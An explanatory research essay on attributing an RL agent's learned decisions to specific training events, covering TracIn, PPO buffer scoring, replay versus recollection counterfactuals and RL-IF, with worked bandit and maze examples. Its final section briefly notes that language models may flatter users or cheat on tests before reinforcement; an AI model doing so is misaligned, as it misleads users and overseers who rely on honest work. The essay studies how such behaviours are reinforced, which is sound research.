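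One test used a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to distinguish mammals from birds, the same example made it harder to learn about sparrows. The influence peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction.

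Retraining without the dog produced a similar pattern. The researchers displayed the sampling settings that best matched the retraining results, so the agreement is a little less impressive than it looks. However, a separate calculation without sampling also gave the same pattern.

In the test most relevant to the historical claim, they removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data at a time, starting at different points in training. Removing it around pass 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, while removing it around pass 6,000 helped the most. Both times matched extremes of the measured influence. The sparrow had an earlier critical period than the cat. So an example's effect depends on when the network trains on it, and a single score for the whole run can hide this. Something similar seems to happen in PPO, where the kind of record that matters most changes over three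 phases of training.

However, the test measured the loss only during each 100-pass window. It shows the dog's immediate effect on the network, while Pope and Turner's definition concerns what remains of that effect in the finished network. An event could have a large immediate effect that later training erases.

Lee and colleagues came closer to measuring a lasting effect in an experiment on a language model with 3 million parameters. They studied induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by looking back at what followed last time. They made examples of this pattern count four times as much for 500 steps, at different points in training, and then continued training as usual. Starting the intervention near the beginning of training delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly. Starting at step 2,000 made little difference. Starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made the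 relevant parts of the network form as early as step 5,000, compared with about 7,000 without the intervention. All the models had the same initial weights and data order, so the differences come from the intervention. Repeating the experiment from other initial weights would show how general these timing effects are.

### Carrying the method over to reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, the dog example exists before training starts, so the researchers can estimate its influence at any checkpoint, even one from before the network first saw it. At such an early checkpoint, the estimate describes what the example would do if someone introduced it then. An agent's training records, by contrast, don't exist until its policy produces them. To say that a record actually shaped a decision influence, a tester needs a log showing when the algorithm used it, not just a large estimated influence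 at some checkpoint.

The method also needs a loss for each record. A natural choice is the negative of the advantage multiplied by the log-probability of the action, because minimizing it by gradient descent produces the policy-gradient update. The advantage must be the one the algorithm used at the time, which is another reason to store it.

Elliott and colleagues' theory instead multiplies each episode's regret by the ratio of the episode's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it. But this ratio can be unstable. If a policy becomes 10% more likely to take each of 20 recorded actions, the ratio rises from 1 to 6.7, and if it becomes 10% less likely, the ratio falls to 0.12. Elliott and colleagues also suggest that related methods, including Bayesian influence functions, should carry over to reinforcement learning.

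This choice of loss can also reverse which events seem to matter. An episode in which the mouse takes the shortest path to the cheese has zero regret, so its loss term is zero for every network and its estimated influence is also zero. But under the REINFORCE updates that trained these agents, only successful episodes changed the parameters. Averaged over many episodes, the two formulations move the policy in the same direction, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which episodes caused the change. To support a claim about reinforcement events, the tester has to follow the updates the algorithm actually made.

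The influence function leaves out how changing a record affects the data the agent later gathers. A short-window test could include this effect. The tester would restart training from a checkpoint just before the suspected critical period, replace the suspect episodes with matched ones for 100 updates, and then let the agent gather its own data until training ends. They would repeat this with several seeds and with windows at other times, and measure the decision influence in the finished agents. Starting from a saved checkpoint takes less compute than training from the beginning and keeps the early history the same in every comparison.

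## Attributing a decision to records within one training round

Training-data attribution can give testers a list of suspect episodes to replace. It estimates how much each piece of training data contributed to the attribution target, a number that describes the network's behaviour. For a maze agent, the target might be the log-probability of turning left at a particular fork.

### From leaving data out to tracing gradients

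Leave-out retraining would need a new training run for every piece of data. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids this by using influence functions, which estimate from the trained network how its parameters would change if one training example counted slightly less. The calculation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum of the loss and that the dataset is fixed. An agent that keeps gathering new data violates the second assumption.

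*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a simpler method, TracIn, which follows the training that actually took place. Suppose the algorithm trains on one example at a time. Each step changes the parameters a little, which changes the target. An example's contribution is the sum of the changes in the target over all the steps that used it. Because each step uses exactly one example, the contributions of all the examples add up to the total change in the target over training.

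Measuring the target before and after every step would take too long, so TracIn estimates each change from gradients. With small batches in place of single examples, the score of record z is

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\; \nabla_\theta f(\theta_t) \cdot g_z(\theta_t)$$

Here f is the target, B is the batch used at step t, b is the number of records in it and η is the step size. The vector g is the gradient of the training objective for record z alone, the direction in which that record pushes the parameters. The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. A record's score is positive if it pushed the parameters in a direction that raises the target and negative if it pushed them the other way.

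The estimate is good when steps are small. In a network that classified handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the estimated and actual change in loss at each step. They also describe a version for developers who saved only some checkpoints. It computes the inner product at each saved checkpoint and adds up the results.

TracIn and leave-out retraining can give different results for the same record. Retraining without one of a thousand similar sips of juice changes almost nothing, but TracIn gives each sip a share of the growth in juice-seeking. TracIn is therefore better at finding events that act together. However, a high score doesn't mean the influence would have been weaker without the record, because similar records might have strengthened it instead. The scores are best for choosing which groups of events to leave out when retraining.

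### Why one round of PPO is easier to trace

PPO, described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), trains an agent in rounds. In each round, the current policy fills a buffer with records, and the algorithm passes through the buffer several times in small batches, updating the policy after each batch. With 2,048 records, batches of 64 and ten passes, a round consists of 320 updates, and each record is used in ten of them.

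Repeated passes over the same data could move the policy far from the one that collected it, so PPO limits each record's effect. It computes the ratio of the action's current probability to its probability at the start of the round. With a common setting, a record with a positive advantage has no effect on the update while this ratio is above 1.2, and a record with a negative advantage has none while the ratio is below 0.8. For example, if the agent had a 50% chance of turning left and the turn had a positive advantage, the record has no effect while the chance is above 60%. At the start of the round every ratio is 1, so each record has the same effect as it would under the plain policy-gradient update.

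Over a whole run, each record also affects which records the agent collects later. Within a round, the agent collects all 2,048 records before the first update, so the round is a small training run on a fixed dataset. The replay and recollection counterfactuals are the same until the round ends, because an altered agent would have had no chance to gather different data. The only complication is that, if advantages are normalized, removing a record slightly changes the advantages of the others.

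### Cheese, corner and three records

A small example shows how the scores work and what they can't separate. An agent chooses between left and right. Its input x has two entries. The first is 1 if the cheese is on the left, and the second is 1 if the corner is. The agent goes left with probability sigmoid(θ · x), where sigmoid is the logistic function and θ holds one weight for the cheese and one for the corner. Both weights start at 0, so the agent initially goes left half the time, whatever it observes.

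For the action "left", the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p)x, where p is the probability of going left. Here that is 0.5x. Multiplying it by the advantage gives the direction in which a record pushes the weights. Suppose the buffer holds three records, and the agent went left in all of them. Leaving out the step size, the scores are:

| Record | x | Advantage | Push on the weights | Score for "left" with only cheese there | Score for "left" with only the corner there |
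|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | +1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | (1, 0) | +1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | −1 | (0, −0.5) | 0 | −0.25 |

For example, A's score for cheese is 0.25, the inner product of A's push, (0.5, 0.5), and the gradient of the target, (0.5, 0).

We can check the scores by making the update. If the algorithm adds up the three pushes and uses a step size of 0.1, the weights become (0.1, 0). The probability of going left for cheese rises from 50% to 52.5%, and its log-probability rises by 0.049, close to the 0.1 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.05 that the scores predict. The scores also correctly predict no change for the corner. The corner weight is zero after the update because the effects of two events cancelled out, which nobody could learn from the finished weights.

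Record A contributes equally to both influences because the cheese and the corner were in the same place. If every record were like A, events would rank identically for cheese-seeking and corner-seeking, and even perfectly accurate scores could not separate the two. Adding 97 more records like A would bring the total scores to 24.75 for cheese and 24.25 for the corner, with the entire difference coming from B and C.

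A tester who wants to know why an agent came to favour cheese *over* the corner can use the difference between the two log-probabilities as the target. A then scores 0, and B and C score 0.25 each. A still matters because it strengthened both influences, but it didn't change the balance between them.

The levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing are a practical source of records like B and C, but a level can contain few of them. In one experiment, the researchers restricted the cheese in these levels to a square region around the corner and varied the region's size. Whatever the size, agents with standard training got low returns when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. If the cheese is two squares from the corner, most moves towards one are also towards the other, so most of the episode's records resemble A. Counting distinguishing records is therefore better than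 counting distinguishing levels.

### Harmful records and wrong advantages

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapted TracIn to PPO by scoring the records in each buffer for their effect on that round's updates. They used two targets. One is the log-probability of a chosen action in a chosen state, as in the cheese example. The other stands in for the agent's overall performance:

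$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\hat{A}(s,a)\, \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

The average is over states and actions from the policy at the start of the round, and Â is the estimated advantage. The target rises when the policy gives more probability to actions with positive advantages. Hu and colleagues preferred this target to the return because returns vary a lot from episode to episode and there is no fixed test set on which to measure them. In practice, they computed the average over the training buffer.

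They tested the method in six environments. In FrozenLake and MiniGrid, the agent has to reach a goal on a small grid. In Acrobot, it has to swing up a jointed arm, and in LunarLander, it has to land a spacecraft. In BipedalWalker, it has to walk a two-legged robot across rough ground, and in Highway, it has to drive a car fast without colliding.

The records that most reduced the return target tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, many of them paired a move away from the goal with a positive advantage, or a move towards it with a negative one. Hu and colleagues checked this by re-estimating the advantages, averaging the outcomes of many episodes. A large share of the most harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign, and the errors were also large.

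The return target can expose faulty advantages even though it is built from them, because it averages over the whole buffer. If most of the estimates are right, a record that pushes against the majority gets a negative score. The method becomes unreliable when the majority is wrong, and Hu and colleagues saw signs of this in a Highway round in which ordinary PPO failed to improve.

For the historical claim, these errors are an example of reinforcement that can't be detected from the rewards alone. If enough of them push the agent in the same direction, it could acquire an influence that can't be explained by any reward.

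Filtering experiments show that the scores identify records with real effects. Hu and colleagues removed records with negative scores from one buffer, repeated that round's training from the same starting parameters, and usually got a better agent. Removing a similar number of records at random usually made the agent worse. When they filtered every round, agents matched the performance of ordinary training in 20–67% fewer rounds. Filtering also cut the total running time to about a quarter when they trained a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to produce less toxic text. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) likewise filters the PPO buffer when training language models.

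The best share of negative records to remove varied. In LunarLander, removing the worst eighth reduced the number of rounds needed by 28% on average, but removing all of them reduced it by only 9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the records' effects don't simply add up. A tester therefore can't predict the effect of leaving out 100 records by adding up their scores.

### Three phases in learning to slow down

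Hu and colleagues studied how an agent in Highway learns to slow down when close behind another vehicle. The agent can also speed up, change lane in either direction or carry on as before. As training proceeded, it became more likely to slow down in this state. In each round, the researchers looked at the top records, meaning those that most raised the log-probability of slowing down in this state.

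At first, the top records had little in common except that their action and advantage made slowing down more likely. The agent had either slowed down and got a positive advantage, or done something else and got a negative one. (In the cheese example, going right with an advantage of −1 when only cheese is on the left would score 0.25 for "left".) The situation on the road hardly mattered, so slowing down on an open road could contribute as much as slowing down behind a car.

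Later, the link between action and advantage remained, but the top records came mainly from situations like the chosen one, with another vehicle close ahead. Hu and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning to generalise across similar situations. When learning had almost finished, most scores were close to zero and dominated by noise, so the top records no longer showed a clear pattern in their states.

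Describing top records by eye leaves room for wishful thinking, so the researchers also measured the clustering. They drew a graph for each round in which every node was a record with a positive score. They divided the scores by the largest one, to put them on a common scale, and joined each record to its nearest neighbours. The strength of each link depended on how similarly the fully trained network represented the two records. The roughness of the graph is

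$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{pairs}} c_{ij}\,(u_i - u_j)^2}{\sum_{\text{pairs}} c_{ij}}$$

where the sums run over all linked pairs of records, c is the strength of the link between records i and j, and u is a record's scaled score. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores.

For example, suppose two records come from behind a car and two from an open road, with a link of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between records from different pairs. If the records from behind a car score 1.0 and 0.9 and those from the open road score 0.2 and 0.1, the roughness is 0.12. Swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 gives each pair one high and one low score and raises the roughness to 0.60.

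In Highway, roughness was high at first, fell sharply when the clusters appeared and then stayed low with small fluctuations. Hu and colleagues found the same three phases in Acrobot. Varying the number of neighbours between 20 and 100 made little difference to the measure.

Roughness can also be low because the researchers divided all scores by the largest, so a single extreme record can make the rest look alike. If one record elsewhere in the graph scored ten times as high as the highest of the four in my example, the differences between those four would shrink by a factor of 10 and their squares by a factor of 100. To rule this out, a tester could shuffle the scores among the records many times and compare the actual roughness with the shuffled average. For the four scores above, that average is 0.43, so a roughness of 0.12 indicates clustering and 0.60 does not. Scaling all the scores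 up or down doesn't change this comparison.

Measuring similarity with the fully trained network keeps the measure the same from round to round, but the graph then reveals only clusters of records that the finished agent treats as similar. An early network might have grouped records by something the agent later ignored, such as which lane it was in. The graph could then look rough even if records that the early network grouped together had similar scores.

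### How far the phases support the similarity claim

The result from the middle phase is the closest published observation to the similarity claim, that the events that matter most to an influence resemble one another. In that phase, the records that did most to teach the agent to slow down behind a vehicle came from similar situations. But the later the phase, the less of the behaviour may be left for its records to explain. Suppose the agent's probability of slowing down rose from 20% to 60% in the first phase and from 60% to 80% in the second. About four-fifths of the rise in log-probability would have come from the first phase, when the top records weren't clustered. To judge the finished influence, a tester needs to know how much of it formed in each phase.

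The way TracIn works also encourages clustering. In the cheese example, the score of a record in which the agent went left is

$$\text{score}_i = A_i\,(1-p_i)\,(1-p)\;(x_i \cdot x)$$

where the subscript i marks the record's own values, and p and x belong to the target. The last factor measures the overlap between the record's state and the target's. The final layer of a deep network contributes a term of the same kind, with the network's internal activations in place of x. Once a network represents all the situations behind a car similarly, records from those situations will tend to get similar scores.

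This formula suggests an explanation for all three phases, although Hu and colleagues didn't test it. An untrained network may represent most states similarly, so that only action and advantage affect the score. As the network learns to distinguish situations, the overlap begins to affect the score too. Finally, when the agent almost always takes the target action, 1 − p is close to zero and so are the scores. If this is right, the study mostly tracked changes in how the network represents the road. Those changes are relevant to shard theory because they determine which events affect a context-dependent influence. But the early pattern follows almost directly from the update rule, so it can't count as evidence for the theory.

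For a fair test of similarity, the matched records should come from the same round as the top records and have the same action and size of advantage. The scoring method favours records from similar states, so the tester should also confirm by retraining that the top records matter.

Hu and colleagues' filtering experiments used the performance targets, so they don't verify the scores for slowing down. The researchers weren't trying to test shards, and they tracked one behaviour in each of two environments, so they didn't test whether two behaviours in the same agent trace back to different records. Highway would suit such a test because its reward has separate parts for speed and for avoiding collisions. A tester could score the same records for slowing down behind a car and for speeding up on an open road, then check how much the two lists of top records overlap.

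A tester could retrain a single round 1,000 times in about an hour, since ordinary optimisation in Highway took Hu and colleagues about 3.3 seconds per round. Each repeat would start from the same parameters and replace 100 records, either the 100 ranked highest for slowing down or a random group, with matched records from a spare buffer that the same policy collected. If the batches come in the same order each time, chance affects the results much less than in full retraining, because the agent collects no new data until the round is over.

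The same experiment would help address two weaknesses that Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, but the repeats would show directly what the agent would have done after the round if certain records had been left out. The scores also assume plain gradient descent, but many developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's updates. Highway and Acrobot used plain gradient descent, so the three phases are unaffected. For agents trained with Adam, the repeats could show whether the approximation holds.

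Repeating a round still can't show whether a record's effect lasts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found records in LunarLander that looked harmful in the short term but improved the agent's behaviour over more rounds.

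## Attributing a decision across the whole training run

In supervised learning, leaving out one training example doesn't change the others. In reinforcement learning, a reinforcement event changes the data the agent later gathers, which makes its effects harder to trace over a whole run. If a maze agent gets an update for finding cheese, it becomes slightly more likely to turn towards cheese, finds more of it in later rounds and learns from that as well.

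This is why the replay counterfactual, which keeps the original agent's later data, can give a different result from the recollection counterfactual, in which the altered agent gathers its own. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both precisely. In both, the altered agent still has the experience but makes no update from it. This suits shard theory, since a reinforcement event is an occasion on which reward changed the parameters. The maze agent still reaches the cheese and the episode still ends, but the agent learns nothing from it.

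### A bandit with two rounds

A bandit is a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and sees only the reward for the arm it chose. With two arms, the whole policy is one number, the probability p of choosing arm 1. Rege uses the update rule

$$\operatorname{logit}(p_{t+1}) = \operatorname{logit}(p_t) + \eta\, w_t R_t \times \begin{cases} 1/p_t & \text{if the agent chose arm 1} \\ -1/(1-p_t) & \text{if it chose arm 0} \end{cases}$$

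Here logit(p) is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), η is the step size and R is the reward, either 0 or 1. The weight w is 1 in ordinary training, and setting it to 0 removes the update. The rule divides by the probability of the chosen arm, so unlikely choices get larger updates.

Suppose p starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.5, both arms always pay, and the agent chooses arm 1 in both rounds. The first update raises the log-odds from 0 to 1, which raises p to 0.731. The second adds 0.5/0.731 = 0.684 to the log-odds, which raises p to 0.843.

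For the replay counterfactual, we remove the first update and keep the second choice. The log-odds are then 0 before the second update, which now adds 0.5/0.5 = 1, so p ends at 0.731. By this measure, the first event raised the final probability by 0.11.

For the recollection counterfactual, the agent has to make the second choice again:

| | Final p if the second choice is arm 1 | Final p if it is arm 0 | Chance that it is arm 1 | Average final p |
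|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the first update | 0.843 | 0.298 | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| Without it | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The first event now accounts for a difference of 0.20, almost twice as much.

The 0.11 is for a single recorded choice, whereas the 0.20 averages over both possible choices. For a fairer comparison, we can average the replay effect over the second choices the original agent might have made, which gives 0.09. The remaining 0.11 of the 0.20 arises because an agent without the first update chooses arm 1 less often in the second round. Rege proves more generally that, for slight changes in an event's weight, the recollection effect is always the average replay effect plus a correction for how the event changes the chances of different later data.

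### Which counterfactual "downstream" calls for

Pope and Turner's definition requires recollection. In their juice example, the first sip matters largely because it leads the baby to more juice. According to *Shard Theory*, computations that led to a reward "accrue yet more staying power by steering into more future reinforcement events". Replay leaves this process out because, under replay, a baby who learned nothing from the first sip still grabs the juice on every later occasion when the original baby did.

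Recollection can make an event look less influential than it was when there is a backup cause, a situation philosophers call preemption. If juice is always on the table, a baby who learned nothing from the first sip will probably learn the same thing from another sip a day later. Removing the first sip then has almost no lasting effect, even though it started the habit. A tester can instead remove all the juice events and prevent the altered agent from having new ones, for example by taking juice out of the environment. The result is then about juice rewards in general, which are closer to Pope and Turner's "similar" events than a single sip is.

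Recollection also spreads an event's effects over more influences. In another example from *Shard Theory*, a baby's random crying brings a lollipop close enough to trigger a grabbing habit that the baby has already learned. The reward then strengthens both the crying and the grabbing. Without the earlier rewards that taught it to grab, the baby might never have got this one, so the strengthening of its crying depends partly on rewards that had nothing to do with crying. Testers who use recollection should expect influences to share more history, and allow for this when they decide how much overlap would count against separation.

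Replay is still useful for the narrower question of which updates stored an influence in the parameters, given the data the agent actually had. But an event with a small replay effect may have been important, mainly because it led the agent to later rewards.

### Three choices behind every attribution

Rege argues that studies of attribution in reinforcement learning often use similar language for different measurements. A tester has to choose separately what to change, what happens to later data, and what to measure in the resulting agent. The following table classifies several methods by these choices, including the moved-cheese experiments, which are not on Rege's list.

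| Method | What changes | Later data | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' PPO scores | One record in the current buffer | None, because the round ends first | An action or estimated return at a nearby checkpoint |
| Langosco and colleagues' moved cheese | The level generator | Each new agent gathers its own | Behaviour of the finished agent |
| Hiraoka and colleagues' work on stored experiences | One experience in a reusable store | Fixed | Performance of the finished agent |
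| Rege's definition | One update | The altered agent gathers its own | Any chosen property of the finished agent |

The historical claim is about the finished agent and data that respond to the change. Only the last row matches that claim on all three choices for the influence of a particular event. Rege gives definitions and proofs but no experiments on neural networks.

### Why replay isn't enough

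Rege proves that a tester cannot, in general, work out the recollection effect by running replays, no matter how many. This is true even if the tester knows how likely every possible continuation of the original run was and how the altered agent would end up after training on each one.

The proof uses a learner whose state is a single number. This number is 0 after an ordinary first update and −1 without that update. In the second round, the learner tosses a coin whose probability of heads is sigmoid(γ × state), where γ is a property of the environment. The learner's final state is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

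In ordinary training the state is 0, so the coin is fair whatever γ is. If the record is held fixed, the final state depends only on how the coin landed, so removing the first update appears to have no effect. But if the learner without that update tosses the coin itself, the chance of heads is 12% when γ is 2 and 88% when γ is −2. The effects of re-collecting the data are therefore opposite in the two environments, even though the original data and all the replays are identical.

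Replays don't show how a changed learner would change the data. The proof doesn't rule out measuring this effect by other means, though, because a tester who has the network can measure part of it by running the altered policy.

Replay can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose p starts at 0.25 in the bandit where both arms always pay. The agent chooses arm 1, and an update with a step size of 0.275 raises p to 0.5. The second update has a step size of 1.5. If the agent chooses arm 1 again, p ends at 0.953. Without the first update, the same second choice takes p from 0.25 to 0.993. Replay therefore makes it look as if the first reward for arm 1 made the agent less likely to choose arm 1. This happens because the rule divides by the probability of the choice, so the agent without the first update gets twice as large an update from a choice it was half as likely to make.

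If we average over both possible second choices of the original agent, removing the first update raises the final probability from 0.500 to 0.518 under replay. Under recollection, however, the altered agent chooses arm 1 only a quarter of the time, and its final probability averages 0.281, so the first reward greatly strengthened the preference for arm 1.

Rege proves such reversals for slight changes in an event's weight, using the same starting point and first step. The paper's informal explanation is less convincing. It describes an unrewarded choice that drives the agent towards the better arm, but under this update rule an unrewarded choice doesn't change the policy.

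### When logged data suffice

Despite these results, a tester can sometimes calculate the recollection effect from logged data. Rege proves that this works under four conditions:

- The learner affects later states and rewards only through its actions.
- The tester knows the update rule and the policy's action probabilities.
- Any later history the altered agent could produce also had some chance of occurring in the original training.
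- The tester can compute the property of interest from the data and the agent's final parameters.

The tester then works out how the altered agent would have ended up on each recorded continuation, and weights the result by

$$\Lambda = \prod_{s>t} \frac{\pi_{\text{altered}}(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where t is the round of the event, and x and a are the states and actions in later rounds. In the first bandit, the weight is 0.500/0.731 = 0.684 for a second choice of arm 1 and 0.500/0.269 = 1.859 for arm 0. The weighted average of the final probabilities is 0.731 × 0.684 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 1.859 × 0.269 = 0.500, which matches the direct calculation.

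An ordinary maze meets the first condition because what the agent sees next depends on the maze and the agent's moves, not on the agent's parameters. A level generator that uses the critic's predictions to pick levels would violate it. If the tester knew the generator's rule, they could probably add it to the calculation, but Rege proves that the effect cannot be recovered when such dependence is unknown.

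"Logged data" here means the distribution of continuations from many runs that were identical up to the event. Developers usually have only one such run. In the first bandit, a single log gives an estimated effect of 0.34 if the second choice was arm 1 and −0.20 if it was arm 0. These estimates are correct on average, but more than a quarter of single logs would give an estimate with the wrong sign.

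Over a long run these weights become unstable, like the probability ratios in Elliott and colleagues' theory. If the altered agent is 0.1% more likely than the original to take each of 10,000 later actions, the weight is about 22,000, so a few continuations would dominate any average. A tester with a checkpoint from just before the event can instead measure the recollection effect directly, by continuing training many times with the update and many times without it. Rege also describes a compromise in which the event affects data collection for a limited number of rounds, and gives a bound on the error from ignoring its effect on later data.

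### Following one record through later rounds

Continuing a run many times for every suspect record would take far too much computation. Liu and colleagues developed a way to estimate all the effects from one run. In April, Rege classified an earlier workshop paper by four of these researchers as a replay method because it kept later data fixed. The full paper, from October, accounts for changes in later data.

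They define the effect of a record z as

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z) = f(\theta_T^{-z}) - f(\theta_T)$$

where f is the attribution target and θ with the superscript −z stands for the final parameters of an agent trained without z. LOO is short for "leave one out". The subtraction is the other way round from the usual measure of influence, so a record that raised the target has a negative value. Strictly, z is one use of a record in one batch. PPO uses each record several times, so removing it completely means removing all of its uses.

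To avoid retraining, their estimator, RL-IF, follows the small shift in parameters that removing z would cause. The shift starts as the step that z contributed, with the opposite sign, and then changes at every later batch:

$$d_j = A_j\, d_{j-1} + B_j\, d_0$$

Here d_j is the shift after batch j of a round, and d_0 is the shift at the start of the round, when the policy gathered its data. A represents the optimization effect, which depends on the curvature of the loss and arises because a network with slightly different parameters responds differently to the same batch. B represents the sampling effect, which arises because a slightly different policy would have gathered different data. B is zero in the record's own round because the agent has already gathered that round's data. The estimate is the inner product of the final shift and the gradient of the target.

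The calculation can run backwards from the end of training, so a single pass scores every record. However, it requires every batch and the parameters at every update, which is much more than occasional checkpoints. It also assumes plain gradient descent, although some of the experiments used Adam.

Liu and colleagues found the misleading records in LunarLander by removing records and measuring the effects after different numbers of rounds. A record that looks harmful at first may help steady the spacecraft, and the reverse also happens. Records from late in an episode also scored too high over short horizons. This could bias a test of the similarity claim, since top records may look alike only because they come from the ends of episodes. The matched comparison records should therefore come from the same part of the episode as the top records.

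### How well the estimates match retraining

The main accuracy test used two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues took 100 random groups of 4,096 records, removed each group and trained for two rounds, letting the altered agent gather new data. They did this 32 times per group to average out chance, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. They used rank correlation to check whether the sum of a group's scores predicted the effect of removing it. Rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

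A separate test in FrozenLake removed single uses of records and measured ordinary linear correlation:

| Scores | Ant, groups | HalfCheetah, groups | FrozenLake, single uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.04 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, which doesn't follow a record's effect through later updates. But the standard errors are large and come from only three seeds, so its lead is uncertain in both robot tasks.

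When the researchers kept the later data fixed, RL-IF agreed closely with retraining, and the agreement declined only slowly as the horizon grew from one round to five. TracIn agreed well for one round but not for longer horizons. RL-IF therefore seems to estimate replay effects well.

### Why the sampling effect looked small

Including the sampling effect made almost no difference for the two robots, but the experiments used conditions in which the effect should be small. The result is therefore compatible with Rege's finding that the sampling effect can reverse the sign of an event's influence.

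One such condition is a small step size. Rege proves that the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the step size for a bandit whose action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In the first bandit, with a step size of 0.5, average replay captured 0.090 of a recollection effect of 0.197, or 46%. With a step size of 0.05, it captured 0.0237 of 0.0249, or 95%. The robots had a learning rate of 0.0001, though step sizes in different kinds of learner aren't directly comparable.

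The test also covered only two rounds, so only removing a record from the first could change later data. Over more rounds, small sampling effects can accumulate, as the bandit shows when we measure the shift in log-odds. With a step size of 0.05 and p at 0.5, A is 0.95 and B is 0.05, so ignoring the sampling effect loses 5% of the shift in one round. For other values of p, A and B depend on the chosen arm, but they still add up to 1, and A still averages 0.95. With both effects included, the full shift therefore remains however long training lasts, while the optimization effect alone leaves an average of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, of it after 100 more rounds.

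Liu and colleagues prove a bound on the accumulated gap, but they assume that the step size shrinks to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, counting from the round that contains the record. With such steps in the bandit (0.05, 0.025, 0.017, ...), the optimization effect alone would preserve 77% of the shift after 100 rounds. The paper lists a single learning rate for each task and mentions no such schedule in the experiments, so the bound doesn't justify ignoring the sampling effect over a long run with constant steps.

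The bandit is an extreme case, because both arms give the same reward and nothing corrects early luck. But a maze agent that always finds the cheese in the corner is in a similar position, since the rewards don't favour seeking the cheese over seeking the corner. Early luck may have lasting effects there too, and such cases matter most to shard theory.

The estimator may also understate the sampling effect. In practice, it accounts for how a changed policy would choose different actions in the recorded states, but not for how it would reach different states. For an agent that turns towards cheese and then sees more cheese, the omitted effect could be the larger of the two. The bandit avoids this problem because it has only one state.

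FrozenLake gives some evidence that the sampling effect matters in other tasks. Including the effect raised the correlation there from 0.46 to 0.69, although the errors are too large to be sure of the improvement. The researchers point to FrozenLake's higher learning rate (0.005) and lower curvature as reasons the effect matters more there. Another possible reason is that the robots, unlike the FrozenLake agent, trained with a penalty for moving away from the policy that gathered the data, which limits how much an update can change the next round's data. FrozenLake is a small grid with discrete moves, so it is a better guide to maze agents than a robot with continuous controls is.

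### What a correlation of 0.2 says about one event

A rank correlation of about 0.2 is weak. If scores and effects follow roughly bell-shaped distributions, the higher-scoring of two random groups would have the larger effect about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true agreement may be stronger, because chance differences between training runs make the measured effects noisy, even after averaging over 32 runs.

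These were also groups of thousands of records. At the settings listed for the robots, a round has 4,096 records, so each group would have had 4,096 records, half the number in two rounds. A tester who can predict the combined effect of so many records only slightly better than chance can't tell whether a particular record strengthened or weakened an influence. The FrozenLake correlations are much higher and are for single uses of records, but they come from a small grid and a horizon of two rounds.

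The scores are more useful for identifying groups of records. Liu and colleagues used the version without the sampling effect to remove harmful records from windows of up to five rounds, then reran those rounds on the remaining data. Agents needed 42.8% fewer rollouts on average to match ordinary training. This is good evidence that the lowest-scoring records were harmful as a group. But a full run lasted 50 to 500 rounds, and the target was overall performance. Nobody has yet shown that RL-IF can trace a particular decision through a whole run.

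For a single event, continuing training from a checkpoint is the more reliable test, but only if the effect is large. In the first bandit, about 26 continuations with the update and 26 without would put the difference of 0.20 three standard errors from zero. An effect a hundredth of that size would require ten thousand times as many continuations. A tester could use RL-IF to shortlist groups, then remove each whole group and compare the results with those of removing matched groups.

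## Tracing behaviours in language models, and how the traces mislead

Unlike a maze agent, which usually starts reinforcement learning with random weights, a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining and often in supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example responses. It may already sometimes flatter users or cheat on tests before it gets any reward. For influences like these, the historical question is which events strengthened them, and by how much.

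Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, has the model write several responses to each prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO then uses these advantages in a policy-gradient update.

GRPO can only reward what the model already writes. Suppose training rewards the use of a certain word, and the model writes a group of four responses to each prompt. If the word appears in one response in 100,000, about one group in 25,000 will contain it. If earlier training has raised its frequency to 5%, about 19% of groups will.

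The size of a reward also matters less than one might expect. If one response in a group of four gets a reward of 8 and the others get 0, the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. They would be the same if it had got 0.08. If all four get 8, every advantage is zero and there is no reinforcement event.

### A planted word with a known cause

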